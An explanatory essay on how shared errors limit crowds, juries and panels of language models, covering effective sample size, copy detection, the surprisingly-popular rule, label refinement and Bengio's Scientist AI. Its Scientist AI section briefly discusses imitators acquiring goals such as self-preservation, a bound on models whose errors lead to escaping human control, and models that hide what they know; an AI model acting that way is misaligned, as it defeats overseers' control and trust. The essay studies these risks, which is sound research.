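The guideline was so much more accurate than the nine doctors behind it only because they made their mistakes independently. If they all learned from the same textbook, they may all repeat its mistakes, and a guideline based on all nine is then little more accurate than one doctor. An imitator trained on what they write has the same problem.

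### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

Suppose $n$ people estimate a number and are equally good at it. On each question, part of a person's error is common to everyone and the rest is the person's own. Let $\sigma^2$ be each person's mean squared error, and let $r$ be the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If errors average zero over many questions, $r$ is also the fraction of $\sigma^2$ that comes from the common part. Averaging the estimates leaves the common part alone and divides the rest by $n$, so the mean squared error of the average is

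$$r\sigma^2+\frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The average of $m$ people with independent errors has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is how many independent judges would do as well as this crowd:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

However large the crowd, $m$ never exceeds $1/r$.

| Size of the crowd | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.25$ | $r=0.5$ |
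|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 4 | 2 |

At a correlation of $r = 0.25$, an unlimited crowd is only as informative as four independent people, and the first ten members already provide most of that information. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and noted that they tend to be low. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, were also surprised by how little one more correlated expert usually adds. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* points out that experts agree with each other much more in some fields than in others, so there is no standard value of $r$.

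The average of a crowd of equally good people still beats each member whenever $r$ is below 1. The limit matters when one member is much better than the rest. If people typically miss by 20 and $r$ is 0.25, the average of an unlimited crowd typically misses by 10. Someone who typically misses by 8 beats that average, no matter how many more ordinary people join the crowd.

The correlation also doesn't capture a bias that everyone shares. It measures how errors vary together around their averages, so if everyone guesses 5 too high on average, the correlation can be zero even though the crowd's guess is also 5 too high on average.

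When people differ in skill, the best weights depend on both their accuracy and the correlation between their errors. Suppose Ben's errors are typically twice as large as Ann's. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weighted average ignores Ben. If it is 0.75, the best weights are 1.25 for Ann and −0.25 for Ben. With these weights, if Ann says 104 and Ben says 112, the combined estimate is 102. Ben tends to make Ann's mistakes in exaggerated form, so his answer shows which way she has probably erred.

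Douven found something like this in the weights he fitted to 15 language models' forecasts. Nine of the models got negative weights. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were and hardly at all with its accuracy, though with only 15 models the 0.48 could be due to chance.

### Questions that mislead most people

Votes have a similar limit. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who see the same evidence but may read it differently. One juror takes the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, and another as a sign of guilt. Each juror is more likely than not to reach the verdict an ideal reader of the evidence would reach, and the jurors' readings are independent once the evidence is fixed.

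Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to match the ideal reader's verdict. But even the ideal reader can be wrong when the evidence is misleading. In an example from Dietrich and List, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. The chance that a very large jury is right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

This limit can be far above what any juror achieves. If the evidence is misleading in 10% of trials and each juror agrees with the ideal reader 70% of the time, a single juror is right 66% of the time and a very large jury is right 90% of the time. To do better than 90%, someone would have to know something that wasn't in the evidence.

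People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating. They may still all be wrong, because they rely on the same misleading figures about banks' health or on the same faulty theory. Even weather that gives them all a headache would correlate their errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) adds shared language and concepts to these common causes.

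Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore let the chance of a right answer vary from question to question. A large enough majority will almost certainly be right about a yes-or-no question if people are right about it more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong if they are right less than half the time. So as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which people are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time.

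Suppose 20% of questions mislead people, who are right 30% of the time on those and 80% of the time on the rest.

| Size of the group | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 1.8% | 80.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A majority vote is at most ten percentage points more accurate than a single person, however many people vote. Another person, Dana, doesn't share the others' error and is right 85% of the time on both kinds of question. She is more accurate than the majority vote of a group of any size, even one that includes her, because the others outvote her on the questions they tend to get wrong.

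An imitator that copied this whole population exactly would be correct about 70% of the time under plain sampling and 80% at temperature zero. It would beat every ordinary member, but not Dana.

The table also shows that the majority does slightly worse when the group grows too large. Once 13 people have made the majority nearly certain to be right on ordinary questions, adding voters mostly makes it more likely to be wrong on misleading ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do better if easy questions are common enough. Their condition requires, for instance, that questions people get right 70% of the time be at least as common as those they get right 30% of the time. The example above has no questions that people get right 70% of the time.

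Their own example is more extreme. People are right 99% of the time on half the questions and 49% of the time on the other half. One person is right 74% of the time overall, but the majority of an unlimited group is right only 50% of the time. A real group would have to be very large for this to matter. With about 100 people, the majority is still right on roughly 42% of the hard questions, and it takes about 10,000 people to bring that down to 2%. An imitator at temperature zero matches the unlimited group immediately, provided it has enough data to learn that the wrong answer is slightly more common on the hard questions.

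### Copying and reliability estimates

Shared errors also distort the estimates of who is reliable. The method that recovered three people's reliabilities from how often they agreed works only if their errors are independent. Suppose again that Ann is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cal are each right 80% of the time, but Cal now copies Ben's answer to every question.

Ann still agrees with each of them 74% of the time, so the average product of her answers and either of theirs is 0.48. Ben and Cal always agree, so their average product is 1. The formula gives

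$$(2p_{\text{Ann}}-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.48}{1}=0.23,\qquad (2p_{\text{Ben}}-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times1}{0.48}=1$$

The method estimates Ann's reliability at 0.74 and Ben's and Cal's at 1, because it has in effect used Ben's answers as the answer key and scored Ann by how often she matches them. The weighted vote then always follows Ben and Cal, so it is right 80% of the time, whereas trusting Ann alone would have given 90%.

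Dawid and Skene's procedure makes the same mistake. It starts from the majority vote, which is always Ben's answer, so Ben and Cal get perfect scores in the first round and keep them. More questions wouldn't help, because the assumption that Ben and Cal are never wrong fits the recorded answers exactly as well as the truth does.

Cal can cause problems even if he copies only some answers. In the next table, he copies Ben on some questions and answers the others independently.

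| Share of answers Cal copies | Ann's estimated reliability | Ben's and Cal's estimated reliability | Weighted vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 92.8% |
| 19% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 90.4% |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 86.4% |
| All | 0.74 | 1.00 | 80.0% |

If Cal copies about a fifth of his answers, Ann no longer looks better than the other two. If he copies slightly more than that, the weighted vote becomes less accurate than Ann alone.

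In a large crowd, a little copying can let one person's opinion decide the majority's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical model in which everyone copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the leader is right 70% of the time, and followers who think for themselves are right 60% of the time. If each follower independently copies the leader on 20% of questions, then only 48% of followers are right when the leader is wrong ($0.8\times0.6$). The majority of a very large crowd therefore always matches the leader and is right 70% of the time, whereas without copying it would almost always be right.

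We can at least sometimes detect copying by a few people. If a fourth person answers independently and is also right 80% of the time, we can estimate Ann's reliability from her agreement with Ben and this person instead of with Ben and Cal. The new estimate is 0.90, and its disagreement with the earlier 0.74 is a sign that somebody's errors aren't independent.

A misconception that nearly everyone shares leaves no such contradiction. Take the population in which 20% of questions are misleading, and assume that nobody copies anybody. Two ordinary people agree on 66% of questions, while Dana agrees with an ordinary person on only 64%, because she disagrees with most people on the misleading ones. The formula then gives these estimates:

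| | True reliability | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Dana | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The method overrates everyone who gets the misleading questions wrong and ranks the best person last. It gives the same estimates whichever three people we choose, so comparing trios doesn't expose the error. People split about 80 to 20 on ordinary questions and 70 to 30 on misleading ones, so we could tell from the size of the majorities that there are two kinds of question. But we couldn't tell whether the 70% are right or wrong.

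### Misconceptions that models learn from people

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. Its 817 questions cover common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, although they were better at predicting text.

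We would expect this result from imitation if a falsehood is common in the training text, since a better predictor reproduces it more faithfully. But the researchers wrote the questions to provoke such errors, and for part of the set they dropped questions that GPT-3 reliably got right, so the 58% is not an ordinary error rate. It also describes models from 2021, so it is better evidence about imitation than about current chatbots, whose developers train them further to give accurate answers.

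### Panels of language models

A panel of models is like a crowd of people. Different companies' models learn from much of the same text, and researchers can ask them all the same questions and count how often their errors coincide. These models aren't pure imitators, so the results show how correlated errors affect a vote, not how often human demonstrators make the same mistakes.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

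| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best model | 90.5% |
| At least one model is right | 98.4% |

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With only three wrong options, some agreement is expected by chance, but far less than that. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The stronger models also led in most areas of law, so few specialists could make up for the best model's gaps.

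Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively contain the knowledge to answer almost all the questions, but that no unsupervised way of combining them can recover it. The 98.4% is poor evidence that the models have this knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The comparison also used a plain majority vote, so it doesn't rule out other unsupervised methods. Weighting votes by estimated reliability considerably raised accuracy for the nine small models that Rozza and colleagues tested, and it might have helped here too.

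The models also sometimes failed together for reasons other than misconceptions about law. Among the ten hardest questions, two required a document the models hadn't received, one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one contained a mistake.

Numerical estimates allow a direct test of the effective number. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

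Two answers from the same model to the same question had a typical error correlation of 0.906. By the formula above, 30 such answers are worth 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas answers scattered evenly around the truth on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. On any one question, the answers were independent of each other, but they scattered around the wrong number. Raising the temperature to vary the answers more changed the averaged error by about 1% at most.

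Using different models helped only somewhat. Their errors had a correlation of 0.591, so even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own answers. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of only copies of the best model.

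When copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93% but their shared error did not change. Their agreement was therefore a badly misleading sign of accuracy.

The source of the shared errors is less clear. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about 17% of the typical model's shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for mistakes in the answer key and found too few to account for the rest. The models may have learned the same wrong ideas from similar text, or the questions may have been hard in a way that pushes any poorly informed guess in one direction.

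Errors scatter more in some subjects than in others. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives a formula for how often all $M$ models in a panel give the same wrong answer. It uses the models' average accuracy $a$, the correlation $r$ between their errors, and the probability $s$ that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer:

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{r}-1$$

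The product is the chance that all the models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that, if they are, they are all wrong in the same way. If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.8% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, all four are wrong on 12.3%. With $s=0.8$, they give the same wrong answer on 0.3% of questions when errors are independent and 5.1% when they are correlated. No method that uses only agreement can catch these errors, because all four models give the same answer.

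Liu measured this for four models from different companies.

| Test | All four give the same wrong answer | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics competition (60 problems) | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, many academic subjects | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Liu's explanation is that mistakes in mathematics are mostly idiosyncratic, while the models share some misconceptions about science. On the GPQA questions where the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer, the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. The subjects don't divide quite this neatly, because on OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems, the panel agreed on a wrong answer 4.0% of the time, more often than on GPQA. The panel's majority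 was also right on only 36.9% of GPQA questions, where guessing would give 25%, so its errors there may come from missing knowledge as much as from misconceptions.

Where errors did scatter, a vote among different models was much better than a vote among repeated answers from one model. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a vote among four models got 21 right, while a vote among 32 answers from a single model got 13. The error correlation was 0.68 between answers from the same model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. However, Liu notes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest model when the models are very unequal in strength.

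In one recent case, a panel did beat its best member. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same search results and asked them to decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.43% of the time, compared with 82.42% for the best model, a lead of 12 questions.

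The errors were at least as correlated as in Liu's panel, at 0.53 to 0.69 between pairs of models. The gain was probably possible because the models were similar in skill. Each was right more than 76% of the time on its own, whereas the accuracy of the models tested on Colombian law ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Pooled medical diagnoses showed the same pattern.

When the three models debated before answering, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of them achieved alone. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models talking the others out of right answers. Without debate, all three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and those answers were right 97.9% of the time. Unanimity was much better evidence here than on Liu's science questions, where a unanimous panel was wrong almost a quarter of the time.

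## Information that can separate truth from shared belief

When all four models in Liu's panel made the same mistake, their answers looked just as they would have if the models had been right. Human writing can contain shared mistakes too. Until the early 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then discovered a bacterium that causes most of them. An imitator trained on medical textbooks from the 1970s would have found almost unanimous support for the wrong explanation.

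Bayes' rule shows why more textbooks wouldn't have helped. Let $T$ be the possibility that a popular claim is true, $M$ the possibility that it is a universal misconception, and $S$ everything people have said about it. Then

$$\frac{P(T\mid S)}{P(M\mid S)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(M)}\times\frac{P(S\mid T)}{P(S\mid M)}$$

If people would say the same things whether the popular claim is true or false, the last fraction is 1, and reading everything they wrote leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who starts at nine to one in favor of the claim is still at nine to one after a thousand textbooks. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. The data fit both explanations equally well, so the answer depends entirely on the prior, which is what the reader believed at the start. Dawid and Skene's method would assign the claim a higher probability with each textbook that repeats it, but only because the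 method assumes that textbook writers make errors independently.

### When the "truth" variable tracks something else

A hidden variable labeled "the right answer" won't necessarily hold the right answer, because training fills it with whatever best predicts what people say. In the earlier example, people are right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on the fifth of questions that mislead them. Predicting that a person will give the right answer is correct 70% of the time, while predicting the most popular answer is correct 78% of the time. A model that stores one hidden answer per question therefore predicts people better by storing the popular answer, and more data makes it more confident in that answer even when it is wrong.

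A richer model could store the right answer to each question and whether the question misleads people, and it would also reach 78%. But so would a model in which the popular answer is always right and some questions are just harder than others. The two models predict the same responses from people, even though the answers they treat as correct differ for a fifth of the questions.

Data from a different population can sometimes expose the problem. If specialists don't share the public's misconception, a variable that predicts the public's answers well will predict the specialists' answers badly. We would then know that the variable doesn't represent a truth that both groups recognize, but we would still need a reason to believe the specialists.

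Armstrong and Mindermann proved a related result in 2018 about inferring what people want from what they do. The same behavior fits both a perfectly rational person who wanted exactly what happened and a perfectly irrational person who wanted the opposite. They showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones, which are about as simple as any other. As in Christiano's argument, some assumption about how people go wrong has to come from outside the behavior. Preferring simple explanations is no safer for inferring facts, because "the textbooks are right" is a very simple explanation of why textbooks agree.

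### What measurements add

Factual claims have one advantage over goals: they constrain each other. If the Earth were flat, ships, time zones and eclipses would work differently, and people have written about all of these without meaning to take sides on the Earth's shape. Text also records measurements, which depend on the world as well as on what people believe about it.

Suppose that, in 1975, a doctor treated an ulcer patient with antibiotics and recorded whether the ulcer returned. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that antibiotics produce a lasting cure in 60% of such patients if bacteria cause ulcers and in 3% if acid does. One report of a lasting cure is then 20 times as likely under the bacterial theory. If the odds were 9:1 in favor of acid, the report changes them to 20:9 in favor of bacteria. Textbooks that would have said the same thing under either theory don't change the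 odds, however many there are.

But a person wrote the report, so it could be wrong. If one doctor in ten would report a cure whatever happened, the factor falls from 20 to about five, and the acid theory stays ahead at odds of nine to five. A second independent report would put the bacterial theory ahead. Reading the literature this way requires a model of how reports go wrong, which is much less demanding than a model of how an entire profession could be mistaken.

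Measurements help less when people interpret them through the mistaken theory. Pathologists had described spiral bacteria in stomach tissue decades before Marshall and Warren, but others tended to dismiss the bacteria as contamination. Some claims also have few measurable consequences, or none that anyone has recorded. Even an imitator that has absorbed the measurements will still give the textbook answer when asked to continue a textbook. Four other kinds of information can help, but each requires something that a plain record of answers may not contain.

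### Asking people to predict the crowd's answer

Someone who knows that a popular belief is wrong often knows that it is popular. Prelec, Seung and McCoy used this fact in 2017 to design the "surprisingly popular" rule. Each person answers a yes-or-no question and estimates what percentage of other people will say yes. The rule selects whichever answer is more common than people predicted. If 60% say yes but the average prediction was 75%, the rule selects no, because 40% said no and people expected only 25%.

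One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes answers, and the actual share is lower.

To see why the rule works, let $a$ be the share of people who would say yes if yes were right, and $b$ the share who would say yes if no were right. We assume that $a$ is larger than $b$, and that people know both numbers but aren't sure which one applies. A person who gives yes a probability of $q$ predicts that the share will be

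$$qa+(1-q)b$$

This always lies between $b$ and $a$, so the average prediction does too. If yes is right, the actual share is $a$, which is above the average prediction, and if no is right, it is $b$, which is below. The argument holds even if $b$ is above 50%, so the rule can succeed when most people are wrong.

In the next table, $a$ is 90%, $b$ is 60%, and people initially give yes a 57% chance of being right. After consulting their own knowledge, those who say yes predict that 80% of people will say yes, and those who say no predict 67%.

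| Right answer | People who say yes | Average prediction | Majority chooses | Rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 79% | Yes | Yes |
| No | 60% | 75% | Yes | No |

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tested it on predictions about football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections, and reported that it did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when they applied it to people with proven expertise. One would expect a smaller gain for future events, because nobody knows the result yet, so fewer people can be sure that the crowd is wrong.

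The rule can't detect a misconception that everybody holds. If all doctors blame acid and expect all other doctors to agree, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so no answer is more popular than predicted. The rule works only if an informed minority recognizes how common the mistake is.

The rule can also go wrong when people slightly underestimate how common a fringe belief is. Suppose 94% of people say that astronauts landed on the Moon, but on average people predict that 96% will say so. The rule would select the answer that the landings were faked. Believers in a conspiracy theory often know that most people disagree with them, so their predictions look much like those of an informed minority.

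An imitator doesn't normally receive survey predictions, but ordinary text contains something similar. People write that "contrary to popular belief" Canberra is the capital of Australia, but almost nobody writes this about Sydney. Such sentences contain both an answer and a prediction of what most people believe. A model trained on text may not give them any special weight, and if it did, it would have to handle conspiracy theorists' use of the same phrases.

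### Detecting copied answers

Copying can make one person's mistake look like agreement between several people, as it did when Cal copied Ben. Teachers are more suspicious of two students who make the same odd mistakes than of two who give the same right answers. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava applied this idea to conflicting databases and websites in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009).

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If they answer independently, they are both right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.4%. If one source instead copies the other on half the questions, they are both right on 72% and give the same wrong answer on 10.2%.

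| What we see on one question | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | Multiplied by 1.1 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | Multiplied by about 25 |
| They give different answers | Halved |

Three shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying, whereas three shared right answers mean almost nothing.

This calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what we are trying to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between the two problems, much as Dawid and Skene do. They estimate the right answers, use these to look for copying, reduce the weight of answers that a source probably copied, and then estimate the right answers again. The procedure can still start badly if several copies of a false answer form the initial majority, because the accurate sources then appear to make mistakes.

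Popular misconceptions are also poor evidence of copying. If nearly everybody who gets a question wrong makes the same mistake, two independent sources will share it on about 4% of questions, and a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only three. The method works best on odd details, such as a misspelled name, that two people are unlikely to invent independently.

Finding the copies shows how many independent sources we have, but not whether the original was right. If every textbook took its explanation of ulcers from one influential book, removing the copies would reduce a thousand votes to one. This is useful because we would be less certain of the explanation, and a few measurements would count for more. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cal, removing copies would leave only Ann and Ben, too few to estimate reliability from agreement.

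### Choosing between two answers

People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have written. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue may see at once that a suggested word fits. A learner can therefore get better information by asking people to compare answers than by asking them to write their own.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used comparisons to repair the demonstrations that a model learns from. Their method repeats these steps:

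1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it didn't see.
3. Show a judge the original answer and the model's answer to each question.
4. Replace the originals where the judge preferred the model's answer, up to a limit of 15% of the data per round in most of the experiments.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised data.

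A model trained on a question might repeat a mistake in that question's demonstration, so each model answers only the half of the questions it was not trained on.

Whether replacing the original answers with the judge's choices helps depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose 40% of the original answers are right, 50% of the model's answers are right, and the two are independent. Then only the model's answer is right on 30% of questions, and only the original is right on 20%. If the judge picks the right answer in 70% of these cases, accepting all its choices raises the share of right answers from 40% to 55%. If the judge shares a misconception and picks the right answer in only 20% of them, the share falls to 30%.

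In most of their experiments, Ye and colleagues used small language models in place of unreliable people. The small models wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons, and larger models learned from them. The tasks were school mathematics problems, database queries and following instructions safely. Larger models trained on the flawed demonstrations did better than the small models, but much worse than when they were trained on correct answers.

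Repairing the data then improved the larger models further in all four combinations of task and model size. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that uses the same kind of comparisons, gave little or no improvement. DPO trains a model to make preferred answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the judge was unreliable, a small penalty let the model learn the judge's mistakes, and a large one kept it from unlearning the mistakes in the demonstrations.

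The judge's reliability made a large difference. When the researchers used a judge that always picked the better mathematics answer, the repaired demonstrations became about as accurate as a model trained on right answers, and sometimes more so. Replacing demonstrations with the models' answers without a judge made the models worse, even though those answers were often more accurate than the ones they replaced. The researchers suspect the decline came from training on unfiltered output from earlier models.

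They also tried the method with people. Workers had one or two minutes to respond to each of 1,000 instructions, and others had 30 to 60 seconds to compare each pair of responses. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker replaced this with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method. For more than 20% of the instructions, people were at least moderately confident that the model's response was better. After two rounds, the repaired data had improved the model more than DPO had, based on scores from another language model.

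The experiments don't show that an imitator can beat its best demonstrator by this method. The larger models had been trained on a great deal of other text before they were given the demonstrations, so some of their right answers probably came from that text. The workers were also rushed, which is different from being mistaken, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time limits may not reproduce the errors of people who find a task truly difficult.

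Comparisons help only when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Readers can check an explanation of random forests by, for example, seeing whether it fits the rest of the question. But to choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, they must already know the answer. People who believe it is Sydney will prefer the wrong answer, and each round of repairs will remove more of the right ones.

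### Checking some of the answers

The most direct way to find shared mistakes is to look up the truth about a few questions. In the population with misleading questions, a large crowd splits 80 to 20 on ordinary questions and 70 to 30 on misleading ones. We can use the size of the majority to separate the two kinds of question, but not to tell on which kind the majority is right.

Checking one question from each group would show that the majority is right on the 80–20 questions and wrong on the 70–30 questions. We could then follow the majority in the first group and reverse it in the second. This would get every question right, beating even Dana, who is right 85% of the time. The people's answers already contained enough information to do this, but we needed the two checked answers to use it.

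With real questions, a group with narrow majorities would contain some that mislead people and others that are merely difficult, so we would need more checks to learn how often the majority was right. If it was right about half the time, reversing its answers wouldn't help, but we would know not to trust it.

Checked answers also correct the ranking of people, which put Dana last when it was based only on agreement. Dana would outscore an ordinary person about 87% of the time on 25 randomly chosen questions with known answers, and more than 99% of the time on 100. But picking her out of a large crowd takes more checks than comparing her with one person. She would typically get about 21 of the 25 right, while about three in a crowd of 100 ordinary people would get at least 22 by luck.

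The checked questions have to resemble the ones we care about, and they often won't, because the easiest answers to check are the ones people already know. Suppose we check only ordinary questions. The majority is right every time, ordinary people score 80%, and Dana scores 85%. The optimal weights are then 1.39 for each ordinary person and 1.73 for Dana, so any two of them can outvote her. A large crowd's weighted vote will still be wrong on every misleading question, even though its perfect record on the checked questions looks like solid evidence that we can trust it. If 100 checks turn up no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, but only for questions drawn in the same way.

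Language models may generalize from easy questions to hard ones better than this suggests. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on answers to easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on the hard ones. But the hard questions in such tests cover subjects like college science, where experts know the answers and have written about them at length. A model may need only a few examples to learn to answer like an expert, so these results don't show what it would do where the experts are wrong too.

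### Scientist AI: recording claims as claims

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, has proposed a way to train a model that estimates what is true instead of predicting what people would say. He calls it Scientist AI and started a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. His main aim is safety, since a model that imitates people may also pick up their goals, such as self-preservation. But the design depends on separating truth from belief, so it is relevant to whether an imitator can learn more from people than their beliefs.

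*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. Before training, a program converts every document into statements that are certainly true. It records measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs as facts, and nearly everything else as claims that somebody made, with the source and date. "Stress causes ulcers" would become "a 1975 textbook stated that stress causes ulcers", which is true even if stress doesn't cause ulcers.

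The model then learns to explain these records. For each claim, the possible explanations must include a hidden statement that the claim is true, and the model must assign that statement a probability. Other hidden statements might be that the author copied an older textbook or wanted to sell antacids. After training, a user can ask the model directly for the probability that stress causes ulcers, whereas an ordinary imitator would give what a textbook author would write.

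This is a latent-truth model on an enormous scale, with a hidden variable for anything that one can state in a sentence. The ideal output is the posterior probability

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is any information that comes with it, $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is a prior that favors simple explanations.

The main theorem concerns danger. It considers the chance that training produces a model whose errors would combine to cause some serious harm, such as escaping human control, even though a filter blocks answers that the model itself predicts will be harmful. The theorem gives an upper limit on this chance:

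$$P(\text{dangerous model})\le C\times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous models in any group when randomly initialized models are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous models within a group. The proof assumes that such a $C$ exists and then takes only a few lines. Bengio and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that both numbers should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them.

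To conclude that the model recovers the truth, Bengio and colleagues rely on three further assumptions. The first is that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world. The second is that the model will interpret the hidden statements in their ordinary sense. The third is that training brings the model close to the ideal posterior on the questions people will ask. From the third, they prove that the model will rarely assign high confidence where the posterior does not. They describe the first two as premises that any real system would have to test.

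A model that matched the posterior perfectly could still be wrong because, as Bengio and colleagues say, the posterior can be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. They call a model "honest" if it reports the posterior without trying to influence anyone, so an honest model can still be wrong. If people would have written the same things whether or not a claim was true, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, even if each statement is marked as a claim.

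The marking does prevent the cruder mistake of counting each repetition of a claim as new evidence for it. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that the model wouldn't believe in a flat Earth even if many people did, because given everything else we know about the planet, a better explanation would be that those people share a false belief. This is a good answer for the flat Earth, where measurements are plentiful. But he also said that for most topics we would like to ask about, such as psychology, history and what people want, we usually have only people's claims, which often contradict each other.

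Scientist AI starts from facts that are in effect a set of checked answers, which raises the same worry that what the model learns from them may not carry over to other questions. Theorems and program outputs cover mathematics and computing very well but provide little information about history. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain claims by many people in many settings, and that translations, contradictions and measurements help determine what a hidden statement means. If the model gave "stress causes ulcers" a meaning other than its ordinary one, it would need a more complicated explanation of all the related text.

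The most serious objection is that the hidden statement might come to mean "people who know about this believe it". That meaning is also simple and consistent across authors and languages. Where belief and truth differ, it may even explain the text better, just as the popular answer predicted people's answers 78% of the time and the right answer only 70%. Bengio and colleagues expect the statement to represent the truth instead, because people's beliefs usually have causes in the world. That is plausible when beliefs are regularly tested against results, as they are in bridge building, but much less plausible for beliefs in 1975 about what causes ulcers.

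This is closely related to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in 2021. A model might contain the information that something is true and still answer with what a person would conclude, because training rewarded it for matching people's conclusions. Answering that way can be easier to learn, because a model that predicts text already needs a good account of what people believe, while reporting the model's own information also requires translating that information into terms people use.

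Bengio (2025) doesn't claim to have solved this problem. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he says that in the worst case the model would confirm only what humans would say can be deduced, and answer "unknown" to the rest. He argues that this is enough for safety, because one could still trust the model when it was confident and refuse to act when it wasn't. But this argument covers only statements that follow from the data with certainty. For an uncertain statement, he proposes asking whether its posterior probability lies in some range, such as 90% to 95%. That question has a definite answer, but the answer describes the posterior, which can assign a high probability to a false statement.

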